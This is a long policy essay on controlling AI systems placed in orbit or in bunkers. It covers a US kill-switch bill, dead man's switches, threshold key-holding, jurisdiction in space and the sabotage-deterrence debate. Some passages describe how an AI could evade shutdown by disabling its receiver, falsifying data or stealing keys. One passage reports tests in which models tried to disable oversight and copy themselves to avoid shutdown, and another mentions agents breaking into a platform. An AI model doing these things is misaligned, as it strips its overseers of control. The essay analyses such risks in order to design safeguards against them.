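There is still time to add a better off switch. Google's test satellite went up only on 2 October 2026, according to *Orbital data centres risk military attacks as AI drives computing demand* (Doyle and Pashankar, 2026). *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes Starmind as a way to sidestep the physical and regulatory limits on ground-based data centres. SpaceX's next application to the FCC, for higher orbits, would give officials another chance to ask how anyone could turn the satellites off. The FCC's authority is mainly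 over radio, though, so a firm requirement might have to come from Congress.

### A bill to require an off switch

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is the bill closest to what Leicht wants. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

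The text on Lieu's website, dated ten days before he introduced the bill, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to outsiders, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. It exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

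Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only once a "covered incident" had occurred. An AI would cause one by interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Unintended behaviour that caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count. The order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary might tell the company only to cut off some users.

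The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 15 per cent of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, and the government would have no switch of its own. Officials would then use audits, operating data or inspections to check that the company had complied.

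Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

If it became law, the bill would probably apply to an orbital AI sold to customers, because none of its criteria depends on where the chips are. Enforcement would be harder than on the ground because inspectors can't visit a satellite. Officials would rely on the company's records and on data sent down from orbit, which a hostile AI might falsify.

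The bill would miss some of the most isolated systems. A company's AI kept in a sealed enclave for internal research would have no outside users, and one that a government built and ran for itself, as in *Colossus*, would have no revenue. The Secretary would update the definitions every year and might extend them. The bill also doesn't count incidents during structured testing, so Broadband Breakfast questions whether it would have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

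A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, goes further in this respect. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend even a company's internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", and so could act before anybody was hurt.

Leicht objects that the Kill Switch Act doesn't help if nobody can reach the machine. That is true of satellites already in orbit without a switch. If Congress passed the bill before launch, companies would have to build one in, which is most of what he is asking for. But the company would keep control of the switch, and the bill doesn't require it to work against an AI that is trying to disable it. The government would have to settle that in its rules, due 90 days after the bill became law.

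### Stopping when the signal stops

An ordinary kill switch has a serious weakness in orbit because it works only if the stop command arrives. An AI that disabled its own receiver would keep running. Leicht suggests that a very cautious government would want a dead man's switch, which shuts the AI down when contact is lost, so that an AI couldn't gain freedom by cutting off communication.

A simple version would have a timer in the satellite's power controller. Each valid signal from the owner resets the timer to, say, three days. If the timer reaches zero, the controller cuts power to the AI chips. Each signal carries a cryptographic signature and a new serial number, so that nobody can keep resetting the timer by replaying an old signal. In 2024, researchers at RAND described a related method called offline licensing, in which a chip can do only a fixed amount of work before it needs a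 new licence.

The drawback of a dead man's switch is that a saboteur can stop the machine without stealing a key, by blocking the signal until the timer runs out. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist quoted by Doyle and Pashankar, says that data centres would become military targets if armed forces used them to aim missile defences, and that jamming is one way to attack them. If such a data centre had a one-hour dead man's switch, an enemy could jam it for an hour and then launch its missiles.

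A longer timer makes jamming harder but gives a rogue AI more time. With a 30-day timer, an enemy would have to block every signal for a month to force a stop, but an AI that escaped its owner's control could also run for up to a month. No setting removes both dangers, so the choice depends on whether a false stop or a late one would do more harm. A false stop is often easier to reverse, because the weights are still in storage and the owner can turn the chips back on, while an AI that runs for an extra month may do things that nobody can undo.

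Jamming a whole constellation would still be difficult. The signal is very short, so the owner can repeat it thousands of times a day from stations around the world, and the satellites can pass it to one another by laser. Suppose a jammer blocks 80 per cent of attempts, roughly what Iran first achieved against Starlink data. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that fifty attempts all fail is about 1 in 70,000.

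The source of the signal is much more vulnerable. If only one control centre can sign it, a saboteur who keeps that building offline for three days will stop every satellite. The operator can build more centres, but each one holds another copy of the signing key that a thief, or the AI, could steal. Whoever steals the key can keep the machine running after its owner stops sending the signal.

Owners can also trigger such a switch by mistake. NASA's Voyager 2 had a timer that switched it to a backup radio receiver if it received no commands for a week, in case the main receiver had broken. In April 1978, its controllers neglected to send a command in time. The change of receiver nearly ended the mission, because the backup turned out to be faulty and the main receiver failed for good soon after the spacecraft went back to it. Voyager 2 has used the damaged backup ever since.

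### The same problem with nuclear weapons

Governments have faced a similar conflict with nuclear weapons. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called it the "always/never dilemma". A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise. Extra locks reduce the chance of an unauthorised explosion but increase the chance that a crew will be unable to carry out a genuine order.

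By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases that winter found bombs loaded on allied aircraft and guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American weapons in NATO countries. The lock is built into the weapon, which can't go off until somebody enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. A thief or a disloyal ally could therefore have the bomb without being able to use it.

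The locks didn't settle the dilemma, because military commanders still worried about "always". Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that the lock would never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code.

Submarines are closer to the case of an isolated AI, because they are hard to reach by design. Until the late 1990s, US Navy crews didn't need a code from outside the submarine to launch its missiles. One reason was that an enemy attack might destroy the headquarters that held the codes or block their transmission. British crews can still launch without a code from shore. Both navies relied on a rule that several people on board must act together, which isn't possible on an uncrewed satellite.

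A coded lock on a bomb is safer in one way than an ordinary kill switch on an AI, because if everyone able to operate them dies, the bomb stays locked but the AI keeps running. A dead man's switch would fix this by stopping the AI when its operators no longer check in, but it could also stop the AI by mistake.

The comparison also leaves out the danger that an AI, unlike a bomb, may try to get around its lock. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the announcement of the Kill Switch Act by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that advanced models in controlled tests tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers to avoid shutdown. Tests like these often put a model in a contrived situation, so we can't infer from them how often models would do this in normal use. But they are a good reason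 to keep the switch on separate hardware and to assume that the AI may try to deceive the people who hold the keys.

### Five key holders

An operator could also divide the authority to stop an AI among several people, as the United States does with the authority to launch its land-based missiles. Each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles has five underground control centres, and crews in two of them must normally agree before a missile launches.

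In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret key among five people so that any three could reconstruct it, while any two would learn nothing about it. The key could be the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each person given a different point elsewhere on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so three people can work out where it crosses the axis. With only two points, the curve could cross at any height.

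How many keys should the machine require? Suppose there are five key holders. A saboteur has a 10 per cent chance of subverting each one by bribery, threats or hacking, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being available when the owner needs to stop the AI. For now, assume that what happens to one holder doesn't affect the others.

If one key is enough to stop the machine, the saboteur fails only if all five holders resist. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the risk of a false stop is 41 per cent. If all five keys are needed, a false stop is almost impossible, but a rightful stop is possible only when all five holders are available, and the chance of that is also 59 per cent. The table shows every case.

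| Keys needed | Risk of a false stop | Chance that a rightful stop works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Three keys give a good balance here. An owner who cared more about stopping a dangerous AI than about preventing false stops might choose two. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the chance that a foreign intelligence service could subvert a particular official.

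They also assume that a subverted holder would still help with a rightful stop, but a saboteur who wanted the AI to keep running would tell him to refuse. If subverted holders refuse, each holder has an 81 per cent chance of being both loyal and available (0.9 × 0.9), and the three-key rule allows a rightful stop 95 per cent of the time.

A dead man's switch needs a much higher chance of success each time, because the holders have to act repeatedly. Suppose three of the five must sign a signal every day to keep the AI running. If they manage this with a probability of 99.1 per cent each day, they have only about a 4 per cent chance of getting through a year without a false stop. If the AI may run for three days after the last valid signal, it stops only after three failures in a row, and the yearly risk of a false stop falls to about 0.02 per cent.

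These results get worse when failures are linked. Suppose all five holders use the same signing device, and a saboteur has an additional 2 per cent chance of finding a flaw in it. The risk of a false stop under the three-key rule triples to 2.8 per cent. Requiring all five keys no longer helps much, because the flaw gives the saboteur all five at once. If the saboteur always compromised either all the holders or none, the risk would be 10 per cent whether the machine required one key or five.

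One event can also make all the holders unavailable. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, holds regular ceremonies to use the key that protects the top level of the internet's directory. Several key holders from different countries normally attend, but in spring 2020 the pandemic stopped most of them from travelling. Some sent ICANN their physical keys and watched by video. ICANN also signed nine months' worth of data instead of the usual three, in case the next ceremony couldn't take place. That was sensible for the internet, but with a dangerous AI the switch would take six months longer to work.

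An operator can reduce these links by choosing holders in different cities and institutions and giving them devices from different manufacturers. It can also rehearse the shutdown, because a switch that nobody has tested for five years may not work, but a real test means turning the AI off for a while.

### Whose law applies in orbit?

A government, as well as the operator, may want to stop an isolated AI, but it needs legal authority over the machine to order a shutdown. For a data centre in a mountain, it is usually obvious which government has that authority. For a satellite, the main rules are in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

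Under Article VIII, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in orbit. Article VI makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space, and requires "the appropriate State" to authorise and continually supervise those companies. A later convention lets only a "launching State" register a satellite, which means a country that launches it or arranges the launch, or one whose territory or launch site is used. If several countries qualify, they agree on which one registers it.

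An American company that launches from Texas is under American jurisdiction. Launching from abroad doesn't necessarily change that. In January 2018 the American startup Swarm Technologies sent up four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission, partly because the satellites might be too small to track. The FCC later made Swarm pay $900,000, but by then the satellites were already in orbit.

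Shipowners have long avoided strict rules by registering their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, under what critics call flags of convenience. Lawyers disagree about whether satellite owners could do the same. Those who worry that they could point out that the Outer Space Treaty doesn't define "the appropriate State" or say how much supervision is enough, so a small country might compete for business by supervising very little. Companies already have some choice of government. In 2021 Rwanda filed international radio paperwork for more than 300,000 satellites on behalf of E-Space, a company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. The filing shows how large a project can go through a country with hardly any space industry, though it doesn't show that E-Space was avoiding anyone's rules.

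Those who think the danger is overstated reply that a state takes a bigger risk by registering foreign owners' satellites for a fee than by registering their ships. A launching State must pay for any damage its satellite causes on the ground, with no upper limit and even if nobody was at fault. The State stays liable even if the owner sells the satellite to someone in another country. The United States also generally requires American companies to get a launch licence even when they launch from abroad.

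That reply is fairly convincing for falling debris but less so for AI. The liability rules cover deaths, injuries and damage to property, and were written with crashes and collisions in mind. If an AI in orbit broke into a bank's computers, the bank might struggle to make the launching State pay. A country could therefore keep a dangerous AI on its registry without much financial risk.

The Kill Switch Act would apply to foreign companies too, since its definitions don't mention nationality. An American official could fine a foreign operator or keep it out of the American market, but couldn't make its engineers send the stop command. The location of the control centre and the key holders would therefore matter more than where the satellites were registered. If the centre and key holders were in Virginia, police could go to them with a court order, even if the satellites had a Rwandan registration.

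### Who holds the keys

Anybody who can stop the machine can also threaten to stop it, which gives them power over everyone who depends on it. In 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to switch on Starlink around Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. He refused, saying it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. A private citizen had decided whether an army could carry out an attack. The issue returned in November 2026, after Ukrainian forces lost Starlink service again. Bernstein (2026) reported in *Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine* that security chiefs in the space industry wanted clearer service terms and control by national governments.

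Moving shutdown control from a company to a government also has dangers. Lieu's office says that the Commerce Department had to use an export law, "awkwardly", to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, and presents the bill as a clearer way to do this. The bill has some limits, such as requiring an incident, a report to Congress and court review. But it would also require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary considers likely to break the law or the company's own terms of service. A government could use that ability to silence its critics, and an unlawful order might do its damage before a court overturned it.

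Leicht shares this worry. He calls detailed remote oversight "tremendously power-concentrating" and doesn't want officials to improvise it in an emergency, then hand it to an unconstrained executive.

The nuclear example gives some support to his concern. Coded locks keep a rogue officer in the field from using a weapon, but in the United States they leave control with the President. They can't stop a reckless President from ordering a nuclear attack, because that order doesn't require anyone else's consent.

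An operator could spread the power more widely by giving the five keys to the company, a regulator, a court, the legislature and an allied government. It could also let any two holders halt the AI for three days, for example, but require a majority and a judge's approval for a longer stop. One angry official then couldn't shut it down alone, and two mistaken officials could do only limited harm.

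Such an arrangement works only if the holders are really independent. If a president can dismiss three of the five and appoint loyal replacements, the president effectively controls three keys.

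## Would rival states tolerate an AI they cannot reach?

A government's rivals won't hold any of the keys to its AI, however it divides them. If they believe the AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, they will look for their own way to stop it. Some strategists think that putting the AI out of reach would therefore provoke an attack, while others think it would remove the temptation to attack.

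### Peace through sabotage

The theory of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state would sabotage a rival's project if the rival were about to build a superintelligence. The rival might use the machine to develop weapons that nobody could resist, or might lose control of it, which could put everyone in danger. Once the major powers understand that such a project would be sabotaged, the paper argues, none of them will expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

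The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each answer a nuclear attack with one of their own. Under MAIM, a state instead attacks before its rival has done any harm, because it may be too late afterwards.

The attacks could escalate in steps. Spies would find out what the rival was building, and insiders or hackers would then quietly damage the training process so the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the attacker could move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, and then to missile strikes on data centres. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

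They also propose ways to stop these attacks from turning into a war. Governments should tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, so that nobody mistakes the sabotage of one training run for the start of an invasion. They should improve their cyberattacks so that they have less need for missiles, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. They should also build large data centres far from cities, to limit deaths if one is bombed rather than to protect it from attack.

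### The treaty against shields

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that an operator could escape sabotage by building a data centre underground. Construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre, and the project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and insiders would still be a danger, and rivals would have years to sabotage the construction.

Hardening might also look like a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state hardens its AI projects and also refuses to negotiate or allow inspections, they argue, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could consider "sober next steps", which the paper does not specify.

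The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. A country that could stop its enemy's missiles might launch its own without fearing retaliation. The enemy would then have reason to build more missiles, or to attack before the defences were ready. Both governments reassured each other by leaving most of their territory undefended, which made a first strike suicidal. The treaty eventually allowed each country one defended area with up to 100 interceptors. It also banned deliberate concealment that would prevent the other side from checking compliance by satellite. The United States withdrew in 2002.

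Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Rivals can leave a data centre alone as long as they could still disable it later, but if it is about to become invulnerable, they have to decide whether they can accept whatever its owner does next.

During the Cold War, the superpowers carefully protected the weapons they would use to retaliate, putting missiles in hardened silos and on submarines so that no first strike could destroy them all. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, argues that peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides constantly threaten one. He concludes that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD".

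The comparison with the treaty therefore depends on what the AI is for. An AI that helps a country survive an attack and respond to it is like a missile submarine, and hiding it could make everyone safer. An AI that might let its owner disarm other countries is more like the shield. A rival would struggle to tell these apart from outside, because the same chips could run either.

### Would the threat work?

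A state has to notice a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state can count a rival's chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had needed far less equipment than leading American models. Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack needlessly, or might miss a new kind of model until it was too late. More spying would help, but a spy who can see how far a project has got may also be able to steal its methods, so the rival will try harder to keep spies out.

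Isolation would make some of this worse, because outsiders would find it very hard to learn what an air-gapped machine inside a mountain was doing. Satellites are easy to see, but nobody can tell from the ground what their chips are computing.

Even a well-informed government would have to decide when to act. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that there is no obvious threshold for acting, so each side would study the other with growing suspicion, which could result in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja do suggest a threshold, the point at which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, objects that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks, before rivals had time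 to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the gap at months or years.

They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested this by taking down the power grid. The example gives their reply only modest support, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack. A blackout is also easier to recognise than a laboratory's gradual handover of its research to AI.

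Another objection is that the threat of sabotage gives a determined state little reason to stop. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives in loses its AI programme, which is also what it would lose to successful sabotage. Since sabotage might fail, the state could do better by carrying on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against such a state, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This benefit is smaller than deterrence, since the project continues. Its value depends on how long sabotage delays the project, and Stuxnet, the best-known example of covert sabotage, may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme very little.

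Leaders may also be afraid to carry out the threat. Rehman and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to the bombing of Fordow.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied the political pressures that might lead to such a war and judged it unlikely. They thought war more likely if a country already had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and wanted to stop others from getting it. If so, a country behind in the race would have more to fear from an attack than the leader, and more reason to protect its machines. Even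 so, talk of attacking data centres may be spreading. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, says in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that the idea is "taking hold in capitals around the world", though he condemns it and names no government.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these objections apply to any race for superintelligence. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and agreed steps and better communication might make them less likely to panic. This is a fair defence of the communication measures but a weaker defence of keeping AI projects vulnerable, because a state can talk to its rivals and allow inspections without leaving its machines exposed to sabotage.

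### Questions nobody has answered

MIRI's researchers treat the stability of such a regime as an open problem. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development, and rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high. They want answers to these questions, among others:

- What activity would count as crossing the line, and could other countries detect it?
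- How much computing would a dangerous advance need? A huge training run is relatively easy to disrupt, but a small amount of further training on an existing model might give no warning.
- How long is the "breakout time", in which a country could secretly move beyond the permitted level?
- Could sabotage work repeatedly, or would each attack teach the victim to close another gap?
- Could a project be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt?
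- Would slow-moving governments have their methods ready in time, and would leaders use them?
- Which responses would be proportionate, and how could the two sides step back afterwards?

The security question is especially awkward for the weight enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues are designing, because their standard is meant to keep out the most capable states, and MAIM works only if those states can get in. An operator can't easily leave a weakness that Chinese military hackers can exploit but a criminal gang that has bought the same tools can't.

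An air gap might make a crisis more violent if it blocked covert sabotage but left the building exposed to missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A rival could no longer start with a small, deniable attack as a warning.

### Strike now or wait?

A hardened site takes years to build, and rivals may notice it long before it is finished. A simple calculation shows why the construction period could be the most dangerous time.

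Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.2 chance that an AI project is a grave threat, which would cause the rival a loss of 100 in some common unit. Striking now has a 0.9 chance of stopping the project, so it would prevent an average loss of 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18. The strike would also cause the rival a loss of 10, including the expected retaliation, whether or not the threat is real. Striking now would therefore leave the rival better off by 8 on average.

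The rival could instead wait until it knows whether the threat is real. If the project is harmless, as it will be four times out of five, the rival does nothing and loses nothing. If the project is dangerous and a later strike has a 0.8 chance of success, the strike prevents an average loss of 80 but loses the rival 10, for a net gain of 70. The project is dangerous only one time in five, so waiting is worth 0.2 × 70 = 14, and the rival waits.

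Now suppose the operator is moving the project into a mountain, and a strike after the move would have only a 0.1 chance of success. Even if the rival learned that the threat was real, a strike then would prevent an average loss of 10 but also cause it a loss of 10. The rival therefore gains nothing by waiting, so it strikes at once, before the move is complete, even though it has no new evidence that the project is dangerous.

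The table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time. A value of zero means the rival gains nothing by waiting, and a negative value means striking is worse than doing nothing.

| Situation | Value of striking now | Value of waiting | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later strike has a 0.8 chance of success | 8 | 14 | Waits |
| Hardening will cut that chance to 0.5 | 8 | 8 | Could do either |
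| Hardening will cut it to 0.1 | 8 | 0 | Strikes now |
| The site is already hardened, so the chance is 0.1 now and later | −8 | 0 | Doesn't strike |
| Hardening will cut the chance to 0.1, but a strike costs 20 | −2 | 0 | Doesn't strike |
| Later strike has a 0.8 chance, but the rival has only an even chance of learning the truth in time | 8 | 7 | Strikes now |
| Later strike has a 0.8 chance, but success only delays the project and prevents half the loss | −1 | 6 | Waits |

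In these examples, the danger of an attack arises while the rival can still destroy the project but expects to lose that ability soon. Moderate hardening doesn't provoke an attack, because the rival keeps waiting as long as a later strike would have a better than even chance of working. A finished site doesn't provoke one either, because an attack would probably fail. Building in secret might avoid the danger, but if the rival found out halfway through, it would have little time to investigate and more reason to suspect the worst.

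The calculation assumes that the rival will learn the truth in time if it waits. If the chance of that is below about 57 per cent, the rival should strike now, even though the site will stay vulnerable. Arnold's worry about a sudden breakthrough is relevant because a state that expects almost no warning gains little by waiting, even if it could still strike the site later.

Much also depends on the harm the rival would suffer from retaliation. An estimate of 10 is probably far too low for a country considering an attack on a nuclear power. A 2 per cent chance of a nuclear war with losses of 1,000 adds 20, which brings the total to 30. At that level the rival wouldn't strike on suspicion at all, but it would still strike a vulnerable project once it was sure of the danger. These numbers are illustrative, and frightened leaders may not make such calculations calmly.

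Governments could try to deter theft and sabotage by announcing penalties in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, to the theft of model weights or attacks on AI infrastructure. Sanctions might discourage theft but would hardly stop a state that feared for its survival. A saboteur who expects to remain unidentified also has little reason to fear punishment.

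### The case for a protected AI

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller, another RAND strategist, describes three ways to avert an attack. A state can make the attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or give its rival something to lose by attacking, such as shared technology. Putting an AI out of reach is an example of the first.

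Putting an AI out of reach could calm its owner as well as the rival. If both countries have vulnerable AI projects, each may worry that the other is about to attack, and decide to attack first. Arnold describes how this fear could keep growing, since each side knows that the other is making the same calculation. A country whose AI would survive an attack can wait and check whether a warning of one is false.

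Mazarr would therefore hide, disperse and harden AI systems, defend them actively, and build spare capacity. He would combine this with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could get through the transition to AGI whoever was ahead. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster during that transition, and it doesn't depend on winning the race or slowing it down.

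Mazarr's case depends on how he expects superintelligence to arrive, which is through many small advances, spread over years and reaching some fields much sooner than others. A rival would then never face a single moment when it had to act or submit. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a much more sudden change, because AI that can do its own research might pull far ahead of everyone else's. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics they answer, doubt that one country could gain such a lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could quickly widen a small gap.

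The other big uncertainty is whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. If a superintelligence could find and destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons, its owner could threaten that country without fear. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, say the danger of total dominance depends on this. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI is unlikely to make such an attack possible. Nobody could test it realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, or disconnect their controls from networks. If Fearon is right, even a country with a much better AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Halving the rival's possible loss to 50 would make striking now worth −1, so it would have no reason to attack even a site that was about to close. But Mueller warns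 that leaders act on what they believe, and a false belief that their weapons will soon be useless could still start a war.

Keeping AI vulnerable therefore makes most sense if one project could suddenly give its owner control over everyone else, and rivals could see that coming and stop it without starting a larger war. Protecting it makes most sense if progress is gradual and nuclear deterrence survives. The protection also has to be in place before rivals become seriously alarmed, or rival countries have to build theirs at a similar pace. This would be easier for a nuclear power than for a country like Iran, because nuclear weapons already give rivals a strong reason not to attack during construction.

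An operator might combine the two approaches by protecting the machines that run its finished models and leaving its largest training sites exposed. A small bunker could hold an AI that helps defend the country, while rivals could still watch and, in an emergency, disable the project to build its successor. This would resemble protecting missile submarines but not cities. The distinction between running models and training them would weaken if the AI in the bunker could do research, because it might help design a better model or improve itself with a little training.

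A rival that couldn't reach the machine could still attack the chip supply behind it, blockade a port or threaten something else its enemy values. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Putting America's most powerful AI out of China's reach could add to that danger by making Taiwan's chip factories the easier target.

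### Weapons for reaching orbit

Leicht applies the argument for vulnerability to space. He worries that a country or company might recklessly use an orbital data centre to let an AI keep improving itself. Other countries might see this much like an unidentified missile launch, and fear of their response could deter it, but only if they have a way to reach the satellites. So if powerful AI mostly moves into orbit, Leicht thinks countries may have to build large numbers of ground-based anti-satellite weapons.

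A data centre in orbit can't hide or shelter in a bunker, so attackers would probably have the advantage at first. That could change if one country launched satellites faster than its rivals could build weapons against them. That country might then dominate space for a long time, because shooting down its satellites would scatter debris that also kept its rivals out. Countries with no space industry would have the least influence over the AI systems running in orbit.

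Leicht admits that these weapons are imprecise and could escalate a conflict. He still thinks the threat of ruining an orbit for everybody would be an effective deterrent, since the country with the most satellites would suffer most. The threat might prevent the industry from developing, partly because satellites would become much harder to insure. Smaller countries that expect to lose influence if AI leaves the Earth may not mind.

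The threat would probably work better on an owner than on an AI. An owner who has spent billions of dollars on satellites has a lot to lose from debris, but a chain of collisions might take far too long to stop an AI that poses an immediate danger. Missiles that hit one satellite at a time would also have difficulty disabling a constellation of thousands. To stop the AI, Leicht's plan therefore needs either weapons that can disable many satellites quickly or AI concentrated in a few large stations.

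### Letting inspectors in

Inspection could reassure rivals without giving them a way to destroy the machine. In the calculation, a strike is worthwhile only if the rival puts the chance of a grave threat above about 11 per cent (10 ÷ 90). If inspectors lowered its estimate from 20 to 10 per cent, striking now would have an expected value of −1, and the rival would not strike even though the site was about to become unreachable.

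Simple methods of verifying an international AI agreement could work soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. It proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because there are few factories and hidden sites can be hard to find. More advanced methods, such as chips that prove their location remotely, need better protection against tampering.

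Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do together. One suggestion is to put the chips in groups of 128, with fast connections within each group but only a slow connection to the rest of the site. Each group could still answer questions in text, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model efficiently. A government could then keep a protected AI in service while showing its rivals that it wasn't using the same chips to train a more powerful one. Inspectors would need regular physical access, and Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want the agreement to succeed.

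A site inside a mountain with one entrance might be easier to inspect than a dozen ordinary buildings, since cameras at the door could record every chip that went in. For a satellite, inspectors would have to do most of their work before launch. In both cases the operator would be admitting inspectors from a hostile country to a site designed to keep them out, and some might be spies. Escorts and approved equipment would reduce that risk, but too many restrictions would make the inspection worthless.

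Inspectors can report a violation but can't necessarily stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a promise to halt development unless they could stop the other side from breaking it. Barnett and Scher ask whether there is an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". They also suggest studying an early international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines. A less drastic treaty might allow bunkers but require their cooling towers to stay above ground, where other countries could disable them if inspectors found a forbidden training run or were turned away.
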